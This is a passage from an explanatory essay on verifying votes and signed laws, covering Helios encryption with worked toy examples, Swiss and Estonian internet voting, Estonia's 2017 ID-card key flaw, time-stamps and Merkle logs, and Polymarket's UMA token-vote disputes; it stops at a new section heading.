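Dina and Farah voted the same way, but their pairs look unrelated because their random numbers differ. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possibility, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

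Dina cannot tell from a pair of numbers whether her browser encrypted a yes. The cryptographer Josh Benaloh devised a test for this. The browser commits to a pair by showing her the pair's hash, and only then asks whether she wants to cast the ballot or challenge it. Suppose the first pair is (2, 12) and she challenges it. The browser has to reveal its random number, 1, and she can confirm on another device that 2¹ is 2 and 2 × 6¹ is 12. If the browser had encrypted a no, the pair would have been (2, 6), and no random number would have made that pair match a yes.

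The revealed number also discloses her vote, so she discards that ballot and casts a new one made by the browser, (8, 18). The browser cannot predict which ballots she will challenge. If voters challenge one ballot in ten, malware that alters 30 votes has only a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of escaping every challenge.

Helios then publishes the list of encrypted ballots, where Dina can look for the hash of hers. Anyone can combine the ballots by multiplying the first halves together and the second halves together. Here 8 × 9 × 4 = 288, which leaves a remainder of 12, and 18 × 2 × 3 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 16. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the pair (12, 16) encrypts the number of yes votes.

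To decrypt the encrypted total, each trustee raises 12 to the power of her key. The results are 6, 3 and 13, and their product, 234, leaves a remainder of 4. Dividing 16 by 4 gives 4, which is 2², so there were two yes votes. The trustees never decrypt an individual ballot or see one another's keys. If the third trustee loses her key, the 13 is missing, and any total from zero to three remains possible.

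### Proofs instead of trust

The second trustee could spoil the count by announcing some other number in place of 3, so she must prove that she used the key behind her public number, 8, without revealing the key. She picks a random number, 5, and publishes 2⁵ and 12⁵, which leave remainders of 9 and 18. She then hashes all the numbers involved to get a challenge, say 4. Her answer is the random number plus the challenge times her key, 5 + 4 × 3 = 17. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so she can reduce 17 to 6.

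Anyone can now check two equations by comparing remainders after division by 23. In the first, 2⁶ and 9 × 8⁴ must leave the same remainder, and both leave 18. In the second, 12⁶ and 18 × 3⁴ must leave the same remainder, and both leave 9. If she had used a false number in place of the 3, she could have passed both checks only by predicting the challenge before she published the 9 and the 18.

Ballots also need proofs, because otherwise Emil could encrypt −2 instead of 0 and cancel both yes votes without anyone seeing it in the total. Each ballot therefore comes with two proofs of the same general kind, one that the vote is 0 and one that it is 1. Anyone who can choose the challenge can fake such a proof. The rules let Emil choose one of the two challenges, but the two must add up to a hash that he doesn't control. He can therefore fake the proof of the false statement but must do the other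 honestly, and a reader cannot tell which is which. For a vote of −2, both statements are false, so he would have to fake both proofs, which he cannot do.

### What an outside program can check

A program that downloads the published data can check the proof on every ballot, repeat the multiplication, check each trustee's proof and confirm the total. It doesn't have to trust the Helios server or the election organizers' computers, but it does need the same list the voters saw, because a dishonest server could show the enforcer a different one. Voters and observers can guard against this by comparing a hash of the whole list.

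A program could have checked every step of the first 2025 vote up to decryption. It would have established that an encrypted result existed and that one trustee's part of the decryption was missing, but not whether the amendment had passed. An enforcer should then keep applying the old bylaws and record the result as unknown, because the members may well have approved the amendment.

No proof shows who was entitled to vote, because the software takes the electoral roll as given. The IACR's roll had faults that a program could not have detected. Members who had opted out of emails from Helios were left off the second roll unless they opted back in and wrote to the committee. According to minutes published by IACR (2025), the association also has no reliable way of learning when its lifetime members have died.

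A program also cannot tell whether somebody cast ballots for members who did not vote. The Helios server decides who has logged in, so whoever controls it can add well-formed ballots in the names of absent members. Those members would find out only if they looked themselves up. Belenios, a later system that French researchers developed from Helios, makes this harder by having a separate registrar give each voter a signing key, but a government that controlled both the registrar and the server could still do it.

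The data also can't show whether anyone was watched or paid. Dina could save her random number, 3, and use it to prove to a vote buyer that (8, 18) is a yes, or the buyer could sit beside her while she votes. Adida recommended Helios for elections where coercion is not a serious worry, such as those of clubs and student governments.

### What the trustees could do together

The IACR explained that requiring all three keys prevented two trustees from colluding to determine the outcome or read individual votes. Under the new rule, two dishonest trustees can decrypt Dina's ballot, but they still cannot pass off a false total if someone checks the proofs. heise online's *WTF* calls the change a slight weakening of security, and it affected only the secrecy of votes. Lowering the threshold for a shared signing key, by contrast, makes it easier to forge an amendment.

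Requiring every key also gives each trustee a veto. If the third trustee in the example sees the 6 and the 3 before she publishes her own number, she can work out that the motion has passed. If she dislikes the result, she can say that she has lost her key. A second vote would then follow after another month of campaigning, with a different electorate. Nothing in the IACR's account suggests that a trustee did this, but a vote on a president's term would give someone a motive.

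### Voting with a false credential

Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed a way of dealing with coercion in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005). Their idea was to let voters lie convincingly. It works as follows:

1. Each voter registers in private and receives a secret credential, a long random number. The authorities publish an encrypted copy of it on the electoral roll.
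2. To vote, she posts an encrypted vote together with an encrypted credential, through a channel that hides who sent them.
3. If someone threatens her, she gives him a made-up credential or votes with one while he watches. The system accepts this ballot like any other. She votes with the real credential when she is alone.
4. After voting ends, the trustees remove repeat ballots, shuffle the rest, and compare the encrypted credentials with the roll without decrypting them. They discard ballots with false credentials and count the others, proving each step.

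The coercer can't tell whether his ballot survived. He also can't easily force the voter to stay at home, because the list doesn't show who voted.

To find repeats among a million ballots, the trustees must compare about 500 billion pairs, and matching the ballots with a million credentials on the roll can take another trillion comparisons. At a thousand comparisons a second, one computer would need about 48 years to do both, and an attacker can add to the work by posting junk ballots. Civitas, which researchers at Cornell University built in 2008, reduces the work by dividing voters into blocks and comparing only within each block. Newer designs avoid most of the pairwise comparisons.

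The demands on voters are harder to remove through engineering. A voter must have at least one moment of privacy, keep the real credential safe, and lie to someone she fears. If she mistypes the credential, the system cannot warn her, because it would also be warning the coercer. Louis-Henri Merino and colleagues tried to simplify this in *TRIP* (2025), in which a machine in a private booth prints real and false credentials on paper. They look alike afterwards, but the voter knows which is real from the order in which the machine printed each one. This protects her from a husband or an employer, but it would not protect her from a government that ran the booths and kept a record of the real credentials.

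### Switzerland's faulty proofs

Swiss voters decide on constitutional amendments several times in most years, and some cantons offer internet voting. Early in 2019, Swiss Post, the national postal service, published the code of a new system built by the Spanish company Scytl. Within weeks, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague reported serious flaws in its proofs.

One flaw was in the shuffle that separates ballots from voters' names before decryption. The shuffle's proof relied on constants that someone could have chosen to have a hidden relationship. Anyone who knew that relationship could replace votes during the shuffle and still produce a proof that passed.

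The other flaw was in the proof of decryption, where the hash that set the challenge left out some of the numbers the proof was about. The second trustee in the example could exploit this. She publishes 9 and 1 instead of 9 and 18. If the challenge is again 4, she works backwards and announces 16 instead of 3. Her answer, 6, passes both checks, since 12⁶ and 1 × 16⁴ both leave 9. The total then comes to six yes votes from three voters. A cheat has little control over the false result, so this flaw was more useful for turning valid votes into nonsense than for choosing a winner. David Bernhard, Pereira and Bogdan Warinschi had found a similar mistake in Helios in 2012.

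Flaws like these defeat the enforcer as well as the election officials. A checking program that correctly implements a faulty specification will accept the false proof, and so will programs that other parties write independently to the same specification.

Swiss Post abandoned that system, and trials resumed in 2023 with a new one. Voters now receive a sheet of codes by post. After voting, each voter compares the codes on her screen with those printed beside her choices, and malware that had changed her vote would not have the right code to display. This defence works only if whoever generated the codes keeps them secret. Baloglu, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) regard the system as one of the most advanced in use for political elections, but argue that it needs computer-checked security proofs and stronger protection against a corrupt setup component.

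A similar failure has since occurred in a government-run vote. In March 2026, the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 online votes in a national ballot that included proposed constitutional amendments, because the USB sticks needed for decryption did not work. The votes were too few to change any of the results, and the canton suspended its online voting trial.

### Estonia's second chance

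Estonia has offered internet voting to its whole electorate since 2005, and just over half of all votes in the 2023 parliamentary election were cast online. Voters sign their encrypted ballots with a state identity card, and officials remove the signatures before decrypting the ballots. For a short time after voting, voters can use a phone app to see which choice the server has stored, and about one in twenty online voters does so.

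The country counters coercion with a simpler method than false credentials. Voters can vote online again, in which case only the last online vote counts, or cancel their online vote by voting on paper. A woman whose husband watched her vote can change it the next day if she has her card and some time alone. An employer can defeat this by keeping his workers' cards until voting closes.

In 2014 a team that included the computer scientist J. Alex Halderman attacked a laboratory copy of Estonia's system, showed how malware could change votes, and urged the country to stop using the system. Estonian officials rejected the advice, saying the attacks were not feasible in a real election, and later revised the system. Unlike Helios, it still does not publish its encrypted ballots. Appointed auditors check the count, so an outside enforcer would have to rely on their report.

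### Phones, polling places and the current dispute

ElectionGuard, a free toolkit from Microsoft, uses much of the same mathematics in polling places. Fulton, Wisconsin, tried it in February 2020, and College Park, Maryland, used it in a city election in 2023. Voters in both places voted on paper and could take home a code to look up their encrypted ballot. Officials could have counted the paper ballots if a trustee had lost a key.

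The argument among computer scientists is mostly about voting from home. In November 2025 the Mobile Voting Foundation, which the investor Bradley Tusk funds, released VoteSecure, free software for end-to-end verifiable voting by phone. Its supporters want to raise turnout and help disabled voters, soldiers and citizens abroad. They point out that many American states already let some of these people return ballots by email or fax, with no way to check what happened to their vote.

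Andrew Appel and other election security experts replied in January 2026 with *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*. They argue that one attacker could change votes on thousands of phones or on the central server from anywhere in the world. Few voters carry out the checks, and malware can also interfere with the checking app. As with ballot-marking machines, a voter who finds the wrong choice recorded cannot prove that she didn't make the mistake. Officials who received 200 such complaints would not know whether they faced an attack, 200 mistakes or a campaign to discredit the vote.

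The supporters have a good case against ballots sent by email, but they haven't answered the point about complaints, which matters most when the result is close and the losing side has reason to invent them. An enforcer doesn't have to settle the dispute if few people vote online. It can count every online vote for the losing side, as the Carter Center did with Venezuela's missing tally sheets, and check whether the paper votes are still enough to pass the amendment. This would have worked in Basel, but hardly any amendment would pass the test in Estonia, where half the votes are online.

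## Estonia's digital identity and electronically signed laws

Estonians can use their state identity card both to vote online and to put a legally binding signature on almost any document. Citizens aged 15 and over who live in the country must have one. If a speaker and a president signed a constitutional amendment with their cards, an enforcer could check both signatures with free software. Estonia has most of what this requires, but its laws still seem to begin on paper.

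### From the chamber to the State Gazette

In March 2025 Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, amended the constitution to take away the vote in local elections from residents who are citizens of non-EU countries. President Alar Karis signed the amendment, though he thought parliament should have analysed the consequences more thoroughly, according to Baltic News' *President Karis approves removal of third-country nationals’ voting rights in Estonia*.

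Members of parliament vote in person and in public, on electronic consoles. Under the rules of procedure published in Riigi Teataja, the State Gazette, the chair confirms the result with a stroke of the gavel, and nobody may contest it afterwards. The voting rules do not require members to sign their votes with their cards, so a program outside the building would have to rely on parliament's system for the totals.

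The speaker then has five working days to sign the text, which goes to the president for promulgation. If both used ID cards, each would sign with a separate key, and the same company might well certify both keys. But the gazette's statute, Riigi Teataja (2010), requires the publisher to keep the original texts of Acts permanently on paper, which suggests that officers still sign laws by hand. A president can sign other documents digitally, as Kersti Kaljulaid did with a resolution on state awards while she was in Antarctica (ERR News, *President Kersti Kaljulaid gives first ever digital signature in Antarctica*). Lithuania's parliament wanted electronic signatures on all legal acts but exempted laws and presidential decrees after a presidential veto, according to 15min's *Lithuanian parliament backs president's veto on e-signing of legal acts*.

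Under Estonia's constitution, only published laws are binding. A representative of the body that issued the law sends it to the gazette and is responsible for ensuring that it matches the signed text. The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs then has seven working days to publish it online, and the online edition is the official one. The statute doesn't require a digital signature on that edition. An enforcer that downloaded a law over a secure connection could verify that it came from the ministry's website, but could not prove this to anyone else later.

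A genuine signature can also cover the wrong text. ERR News' *President refuses to proclaim Employment Contracts Act amendments* describes a law whose wording changed after parliament had passed it. The version that members approved required flexible-hours agreements to cover how working hours are recorded. Someone then changed a cross-reference from subsection 7 to subsection 6, so the agreements had to cover the employee's right to refuse extra hours instead. President Karis learned of the change from a notice of correction that came with the law, and he sent the law back. Without the notice, he might have signed a text that parliament never passed. An enforcer could guard against this by obtaining a hash of the final text before the vote and comparing it with the hash of the published law.

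### How a card identifies a person

The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonian electronic identity ecosystem* (2025) explains how the state ties a key to a person. The police verify a person's identity and record them in the population register under a national identification number, which is public by design and normally stays the same for life. The identity card's chip holds two private keys, one for logging in and one for signing, each with its own PIN.

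A company then issues a key certificate, a signed file that links the matching public key to the holder's name and number. SK ID Solutions, founded by banks and telecoms firms, did this for many years. Zetes Estonia was due to take over for new identity cards at the end of 2025. The Information System Authority keeps Estonia's list of trusted companies, and the European Commission publishes a list of all the national lists.

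To check a signature, the enforcer would confirm that it matches the signer's public key, that a listed company issued the certificate for that key, and that the company had not suspended or revoked the certificate when the person signed. The trust anchor is the key that signs the list of companies.

These checks could show that Alar Karis signed, but not that he was president at the time. Cards also expire after five years, and replacing a lost card means issuing new keys. The enforcer should therefore link the office to the holder's identification number and the dates of the term, and it needs separate evidence each time a new president takes office. Otherwise it could accept laws that a former president signed after leaving office.

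### Gazettes that sign their own files

The EU's Official Journal has gone further than Estonia's gazette. Its electronic edition has been the authentic one since July 2013, and a printed edition has legal force only when a computer failure prevents electronic publication. The EU's Publications Office signs the files electronically, and the US Government Publishing Office does the same with its PDFs of laws, so anyone can check that a saved copy hasn't been altered since it was signed. But the legal original of an American law is still the copy that the presiding officers and the President sign. Both electronic signatures are the publisher's, so a signature of this kind would be as valid on the altered text of the Estonian employment law as on the correct text.

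Other Europeans may soon have something like the Estonian card. A 2024 regulation gave every EU member state until the end of 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores identity documents and can make legally binding signatures. Countries have tested wallets across borders since 2023. Each wallet will still depend on a national authority to establish its holder's identity.

### The flawed cards of 2017

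The security of an RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, whose product is public. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so the manufacturer Infineon used a shortcut. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, a firm that worked on the repair, explains that the shortcut made the primes follow a pattern.

A small example shows the problem. A prime larger than 5 leaves one of eight remainders when divided by 30: 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29. Suppose a chip chooses only primes that leave the same remainder as some power of 7, which limits the remainders to 1, 7, 13 and 19. An attacker then has half as many remainders to try. The public key also reveals the shortcut, because the product of two such primes always leaves one of the same four remainders. For instance, 37 × 43 = 1,591, which leaves 1.

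Infineon's chips used a divisor hundreds of digits long, and the loss was far more than half. An attacker with only the public key needed to try about 17 billion possibilities to break a 2,048-bit key. This would take one processor about 140 years, but many processors could share the work, and the electricity would cost about $1,000.

A research team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic warned Estonia of a vulnerability in its ID cards on 30 August 2017. The Information System Authority had earlier received a tip that Austria had cancelled key certificates because of a problem, but decided the problem did not affect Estonian cards, according to Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*. Even when the researchers published a summary, the police saw no reason to suspend the cards, according to the Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*.

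The flaw affected 800,000 cards, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* gives 760,000, about half the population. Cybernetica estimated that replacing all the cards would have taken at least a year. The chips could also make signatures with elliptic curves, a different kind of mathematics, and Estonia could already update cards over the internet.

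The state began issuing cards with the new kind of key on 25 October. It blocked the certificates for the old keys on 3 November, 65 days after the researchers' warning. Holders had until the end of March 2018 to update their cards online or at a police office. The prime minister said he knew of no identity theft.

### Laws signed with a weak key

If the speaker and the president had signed laws with affected cards, which Estonia had been issuing since October 2014, the problem would have covered three years of laws. An enforcer that rejected every signature from those cards would have rejected many genuine laws. If it had accepted them all, it could have accepted a law forged by breaking both officers' keys, which would have cost about $2,000 in electricity.

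Dates help to distinguish genuine signatures from forged ones. Legally binding digital signatures in Estonia carry a time-stamp from a separate service. Cybernetica argues that this keeps older signatures provable, since the time-stamp shows that someone signed before the flaw became known. This is good evidence against forgery by most people, but weaker evidence against forgery by anyone who had found the flaw earlier and kept it secret.

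Laws also leave more evidence than private contracts do. A genuine law would have had a public vote and a gazette entry from when it was passed, and members of parliament would probably have noticed a law they had never passed. The enforcer should have kept obeying laws backed by that evidence and refused any document that lacked it and first surfaced after the warning. It could also have asked the speaker and the president to use their new keys to sign a list of the affected laws' hashes.

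A constitutional amendment would have caused less trouble, because under Estonia's constitution an amendment takes effect no earlier than three months after promulgation. An amendment promulgated on 30 August could not have taken effect before 30 November, and the president would have had a safe key by then.

### Time-stamps and re-signing

If a signature algorithm fails in 2040, a forger can produce a valid signature on a false amendment and date it 2025. Before the algorithm fails, someone therefore has to record which signatures already exist.

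A time-stamping service does this by taking the hash of a signed document, adding the date and signing the two together. But the time-stamp is itself a signature, so it ages too. The remedy is to renew it as follows:

1. In 2025 the president signs an amendment with an elliptic-curve key, and a service time-stamps it with the same kind of key.
2. In 2030, while those keys are still safe, an archive collects the amendment, the signature, the key certificate, proof that the certificate was valid, and the first time-stamp. A service time-stamps the whole bundle with a newer algorithm.
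3. In 2040 a forger can imitate everything from 2025, but he cannot get a time-stamp from 2030.

The archive has to repeat the second step before each new algorithm fails. A renewal made after the failure does not prove that a record is genuine, because someone could already have forged it. The Estonian Information System Authority says that Estonia currently has no public service for this, so an enforcer would have to renew its own records.

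### How long the algorithms may last

After the card crisis, experts quoted in *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (Schneier, 2017) advised Estonia to plan for replacing its algorithms. The elliptic curves used to fix the cards are already due for replacement, because a large quantum computer could break them. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plans. The agency will discourage RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

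AI has made such dates less certain. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had broken a small version of HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering, in a few hours on one server. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) stresses that no deployed system used HAWK. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents and human experts had found two weaknesses in old 1,024-bit RSA, one of which bypasses older protections on digital signatures (Digg, 2026, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*). Estonia's first identity cards had keys of that length, so documents signed with them need a later time-stamp.

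ML-DSA, one of NIST's quantum-resistant replacements for current signature standards, relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than experts had thought possible, at least when the problems are very large.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that, at the sizes used in practice, the new algorithm needs much more computation than the best earlier attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-DSA. But the group expects the attack to improve soon and recommends choosing the highest security levels, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can replace a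 scheme quickly.

On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). NIST (2026) said the next day that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to move to them faster. It added that it and other cryptographers should re-evaluate their projections because AI was advancing so fast.

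An enforcer could follow the review group's advice by requiring two signatures on every amendment, one with ML-DSA and one with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions. A forger would have to break both. The enforcer should also renew its time-stamps every few years even if no weakness has been announced, since the people who discover one may keep it secret.

### A log that is hard to rewrite

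None of this protects against a government that controls the keys. In the imaginary country of the earlier examples, the president could order the police to register a new card in the certifying officer's name and give it to an ally, whose signature would then pass every check. If the president also controlled the time-stamping service, he could give the document any date he liked.

A public append-only log makes this harder to hide. Anyone can read it, and its operator can add entries but cannot change old ones without detection. The log usually uses a Merkle tree, which condenses all the entries into one number.

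Suppose the log has four laws whose hashes are 12, 45, 7 and 30. To combine two hashes, the operator multiplies the first by 10, adds the second and keeps the remainder after division by 97.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **First and second laws** | 10 × 12 + 45 = 165 | 68 |
| **Third and fourth laws** | 10 × 7 + 30 = 100 | 3 |
| **Both pairs** | 10 × 68 + 3 = 683 | 4 |

The last result, 4, is the root. The operator publishes it, and newspapers, opposition parties and foreign archives keep copies. If the government later replaces the second law with a version whose hash is 46, the first pair gives 69 and the root becomes 14, which doesn't match any saved copy. With real hashes, nobody can feasibly find a false law that leaves the root unchanged.

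An enforcer can check one law without downloading the rest. To check the third law, it needs only the fourth law's hash (30) and the first pair's result (68) to arrive at 4. In a log of a million laws, it would need about 20 such numbers.

Adding a fifth law with the hash 21 gives a new root, 10 × 4 + 21 = 61. Anyone who saved the old root can confirm that the new root includes it, which shows that the first four laws are still there. To backdate an amendment to last year, a government would have to insert it among the old entries, which would change the roots people had already saved.

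The log can also expose conflicting versions of an amendment. Suppose the government gives the enforcer an amendment with a seven-year presidential term and shows the public one with a five-year term. It can put both in the same log, where anyone can see them, or run two logs with different roots. The enforcer can detect a second log only by comparing roots with people outside the government's control. If the government controls all the enforcer's connections, the enforcer can't make that comparison, and the log it receives will appear consistent.

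To detect changes like the one in Estonia's employment law, parliament could log the final text before the vote and the members' votes right after it. Anyone could then see a mismatch with the published law. But the log would not reveal an amendment that officials never entered, or show whether members had voted freely. In 1933, the German parliament could have logged the Enabling Act on the right day, in a single version and with the correct vote totals, even though its members had not voted freely.

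## Token votes on blockchains: Polymarket's disputed facts and the Beanstalk takeover

A public log can preserve what people enter, but someone still has to report what happened in the world. Blockchain developers have tried two ways around this oracle problem. The betting site Polymarket pays people to vote on disputed facts. Other projects make the decision itself on the chain, so nobody has to report it. In April 2022 a thief used one such system, Beanstalk, to pass a proposal that gave him its members' deposits.

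### A deposit, two hours and a vote

Polymarket's customers bet on questions such as whether two countries will sign an agreement by a certain date. A share in the right answer pays $1 and a share in the wrong one pays nothing. To settle most questions, Polymarket uses UMA, an "optimistic" oracle, meaning that it accepts an answer unless somebody objects. Polymarket describes the procedure as follows:

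1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by putting down the same amount. If nobody does, the answer becomes final and the proposer gets the deposit back with a reward.
3. A dispute starts a second round with a new proposal.
4. If someone disputes that one too, holders of the UMA token debate the evidence for a day or two and then vote.

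Only holders who have staked (locked up) their tokens can vote. UMA gives them 24 hours to submit votes in secret and another 24 to reveal them, so that nobody can copy another holder's vote. An answer needs 65% of the staked tokens to win. Holders who backed another answer or did not vote lose a small part of their stake (0.1%, according to the Polymarket Guide) to those who voted for the winning answer.

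Voters therefore earn money by matching the majority. In theory, the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on without talking. The system works less well when voters can talk, as they do during the debate, or when one holder has so many tokens that the others expect him to win.

Few answers get that far. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. The other 99% were not necessarily right, because a false answer also becomes final if nobody notices it within two hours. Someone can also delay a true answer for four to six days with two deposits totaling only about $1,500.

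### The mineral deal and the suit

In March 2025 people could bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April, in a market with about $7 million in trades. Someone proposed "yes" as the answer although the two governments had not reached an agreement, and the oracle accepted it after a challenge (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Oracle Is Not Enough*). The governments signed a deal on 30 April, after the market's deadline.

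Many users blamed one large token holder, who was widely said to have cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, about a quarter of the vote. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* instead names BornTooLate.eth, an account with about 1.3 million tokens. Neither figure amounts to a 65% majority, so others must have voted the same way, perhaps because they expected that side to win. The same report also found that nobody seemed to have made much money from the false result, which weakens the theory that someone rigged the vote for profit.

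Polymarket admitted that the market had resolved too soon, Malwa (2025) reported. But it denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds.

A larger dispute that summer was over whether President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July, a question on which more than $200 million changed hands. Under the rules, "a consensus of credible reporting" would decide the answer. At a NATO summit on 24 June he wore a black jacket with matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. Polymarket published a clarification that credible reporting had not confirmed that he had worn one, and in July the token holders settled on "no". The menswear writer Derek Guy thought that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not see it as one.

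Everyone could see the photographs, but the rules of the bet had not specified what counts as a suit, so better evidence would not have settled it. Liu and colleagues leave such questions out of their security analysis because a system cannot fairly punish voters for missing the correct answer when there isn't one.

### Approved proposers and interested voters

Polymarket and UMA have since restricted who can propose answers. Poettcker's *UMIP-189* (2025) proposed a version of the oracle that Polymarket would manage, and UMA's token holders approved it on 6 August 2025. The new version accepts proposals only from approved addresses, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported 177 approved addresses and a first-month fall of 59% in incorrect proposals and 68% in disputes. Proposers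 qualify through a record of accurate answers, but UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* gives Risk Labs, the organisation that develops UMA, discretion over the list.

This was a sensible response to the most common fault, since 1,792 of the 3,323 past votes that Liu and colleagues examined ended in the verdict "too early". But it did not change who voted. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about a fifth of disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes. By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration that year, more than in all of 2025.

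One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted that he regularly voted on questions he had bet on. He told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Someone with nothing at stake does have little reason to read the evidence. Liu and colleagues propose paying voters to do this work. They estimate that if checking a question cost each voter $4 on average, a total reward of under $500 would attract enough voters for 99% of the questions their system could handle.

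A dispute in June 2026 concerned a Polymarket market on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Strategy sold some before the deadline but announced the sale afterwards. Polymarket issued a clarification on 1 June, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power then backed "no". The Defiant put the amount in dispute at $85 million. Traders have sued over the ruling. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's method of finding the truth is open to manipulation.

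The 98.6% vote for "no" is weak evidence that "no" was right, because voters who expected it to win would have lost money by voting against it. An enforcer could face the same question about an amendment if the last state ratified before a deadline but its notice arrived afterward. The amendment rule should specify which date counts, and it should do so before anyone knows whom the answer will help.

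Other disputes have also been about wording. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes one over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports that a bet on bitcoin wallets attributed to the currency's unknown inventor was in final review on 6 December after challenges to two "yes" proposals.

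Whoever writes the clarifications may therefore have more influence than the voters. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that came from question creators. He also found that the contract code lets administrators pause a question and settle it by hand after a waiting period, though the code doesn't show that they have done so. The security firm OpenZeppelin audited a replacement contract in July 2026 and described a similar set of trusted operators. The firm also noted that nothing on the chain limits how long a question can stay unresolved.

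### What it costs to buy an answer

A token vote is safe from an attacker motivated only by money if corrupting it costs more than he would gain. Suppose holders have staked 20 million tokens worth $2 each. The attacker needs 65% of them, or 13 million, which cost him $26 million if his buying does not raise the price. He holds bets that will pay him $10 million if the vote produces a false "yes".

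The attack costs him much less than $26 million, because he still owns the tokens afterwards. The penalty for voting with the minority doesn't deter him, since he holds the majority, and he collects 0.1% of the other 7 million tokens, worth $14,000. UMA relies mainly on the token's price falling once people see that the oracle is corrupt. Holders must wait a week to withdraw their stake, so they cannot sell before the price falls. The attacker profits if the price falls by less than 38%, but if it halves, his tokens lose $13 million in value and he would have done better to stay honest.

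Liu and colleagues propose a more certain penalty. A trusted panel would review any appealed vote and confiscate the stake behind a false answer. If the attacker would lose everything he voted with, a total stake of $15.4 million would be enough to deter him, because 65% of that is $10 million. They compared this requirement with the actual stakes behind 3,029 challenged Polymarket questions and found 24 where the money bet on the question exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. One attacker would rarely hold all the winning bets, so these questions were possible targets rather than signs of fraud.

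Their panel would punish dishonest voters but would not reverse the result. That may be acceptable for a bet, because the confiscated tokens can compensate the losers. If a false vote gives a president two more years in office, compensation cannot undo what he does in that time.

The calculation also fails when the prize is control of a state, because nobody can look up the value of a presidency. In an early version of the oracle, the most an attacker could gain was public. UMA measured it by the collateral in the contracts that relied on the oracle, and promised that a majority of the tokens would cost more than that. Suppose the government of the imaginary country spends $20 billion a year, and a president who stays for two extra years can divert 1% of the spending in that time, or $400 million, to himself and his friends. To deter him, the total stake would have to be about $615 million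 even if he lost all the tokens he used, and about $1.2 billion if their price only halved.

Even those figures hold only if he pays for the tokens with his own money and cares about losing it. He could buy them with public funds or send police to pressure the largest holders, and if leaving office means going to prison, he may not care about the price. Raising the stake helps against speculators, but an enforcer can't rely on it to stop a government.

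### Data feeds and AI judges

Some questions don't need a vote. To settle bets on whether bitcoin will rise or fall over a set period, Polymarket uses average prices from Chainlink, a network that collects data from many sources. A common way to combine reports from several sources is to take the middle value. If five honest reporters give prices of 100, 101, 101, 102 and 103 dollars, and two liars report 900, the middle value is 102. It stays within the range of the honest reports as long as the liars are a minority.

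Liu and colleagues point out that fixed feeds cannot settle questions that require interpretation. They also cite research on traders who move a price just before the feed records it, so the feed accurately reports a manipulated price. Both problems would affect an enforcer that pooled news reports of an amendment. Seven agencies might all rely on the same false certificate, or correctly report a vote that legislators had cast under threat.

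Language models can at least read the rules of a question. Kota, whose models tended to make the same mistakes, suggests using AI for clear questions and leaving ambiguous ones to human arbitrators. This would save a lot of work, but a competent forger would try to make his amendment look like a clear case so that no human would review it.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) looks at how language models might help with the Polymarket disputes that UMA decides, and warns that a few large holders can influence the vote. Past votes are a poor standard for grading such models, because a model that correctly said in March 2025 that Ukraine had not agreed to the mineral deal would be marked wrong. Models have no bets, but whoever chooses the model and its sources can influence the answer as much as a large token holder can.

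### An amendment passed with borrowed votes

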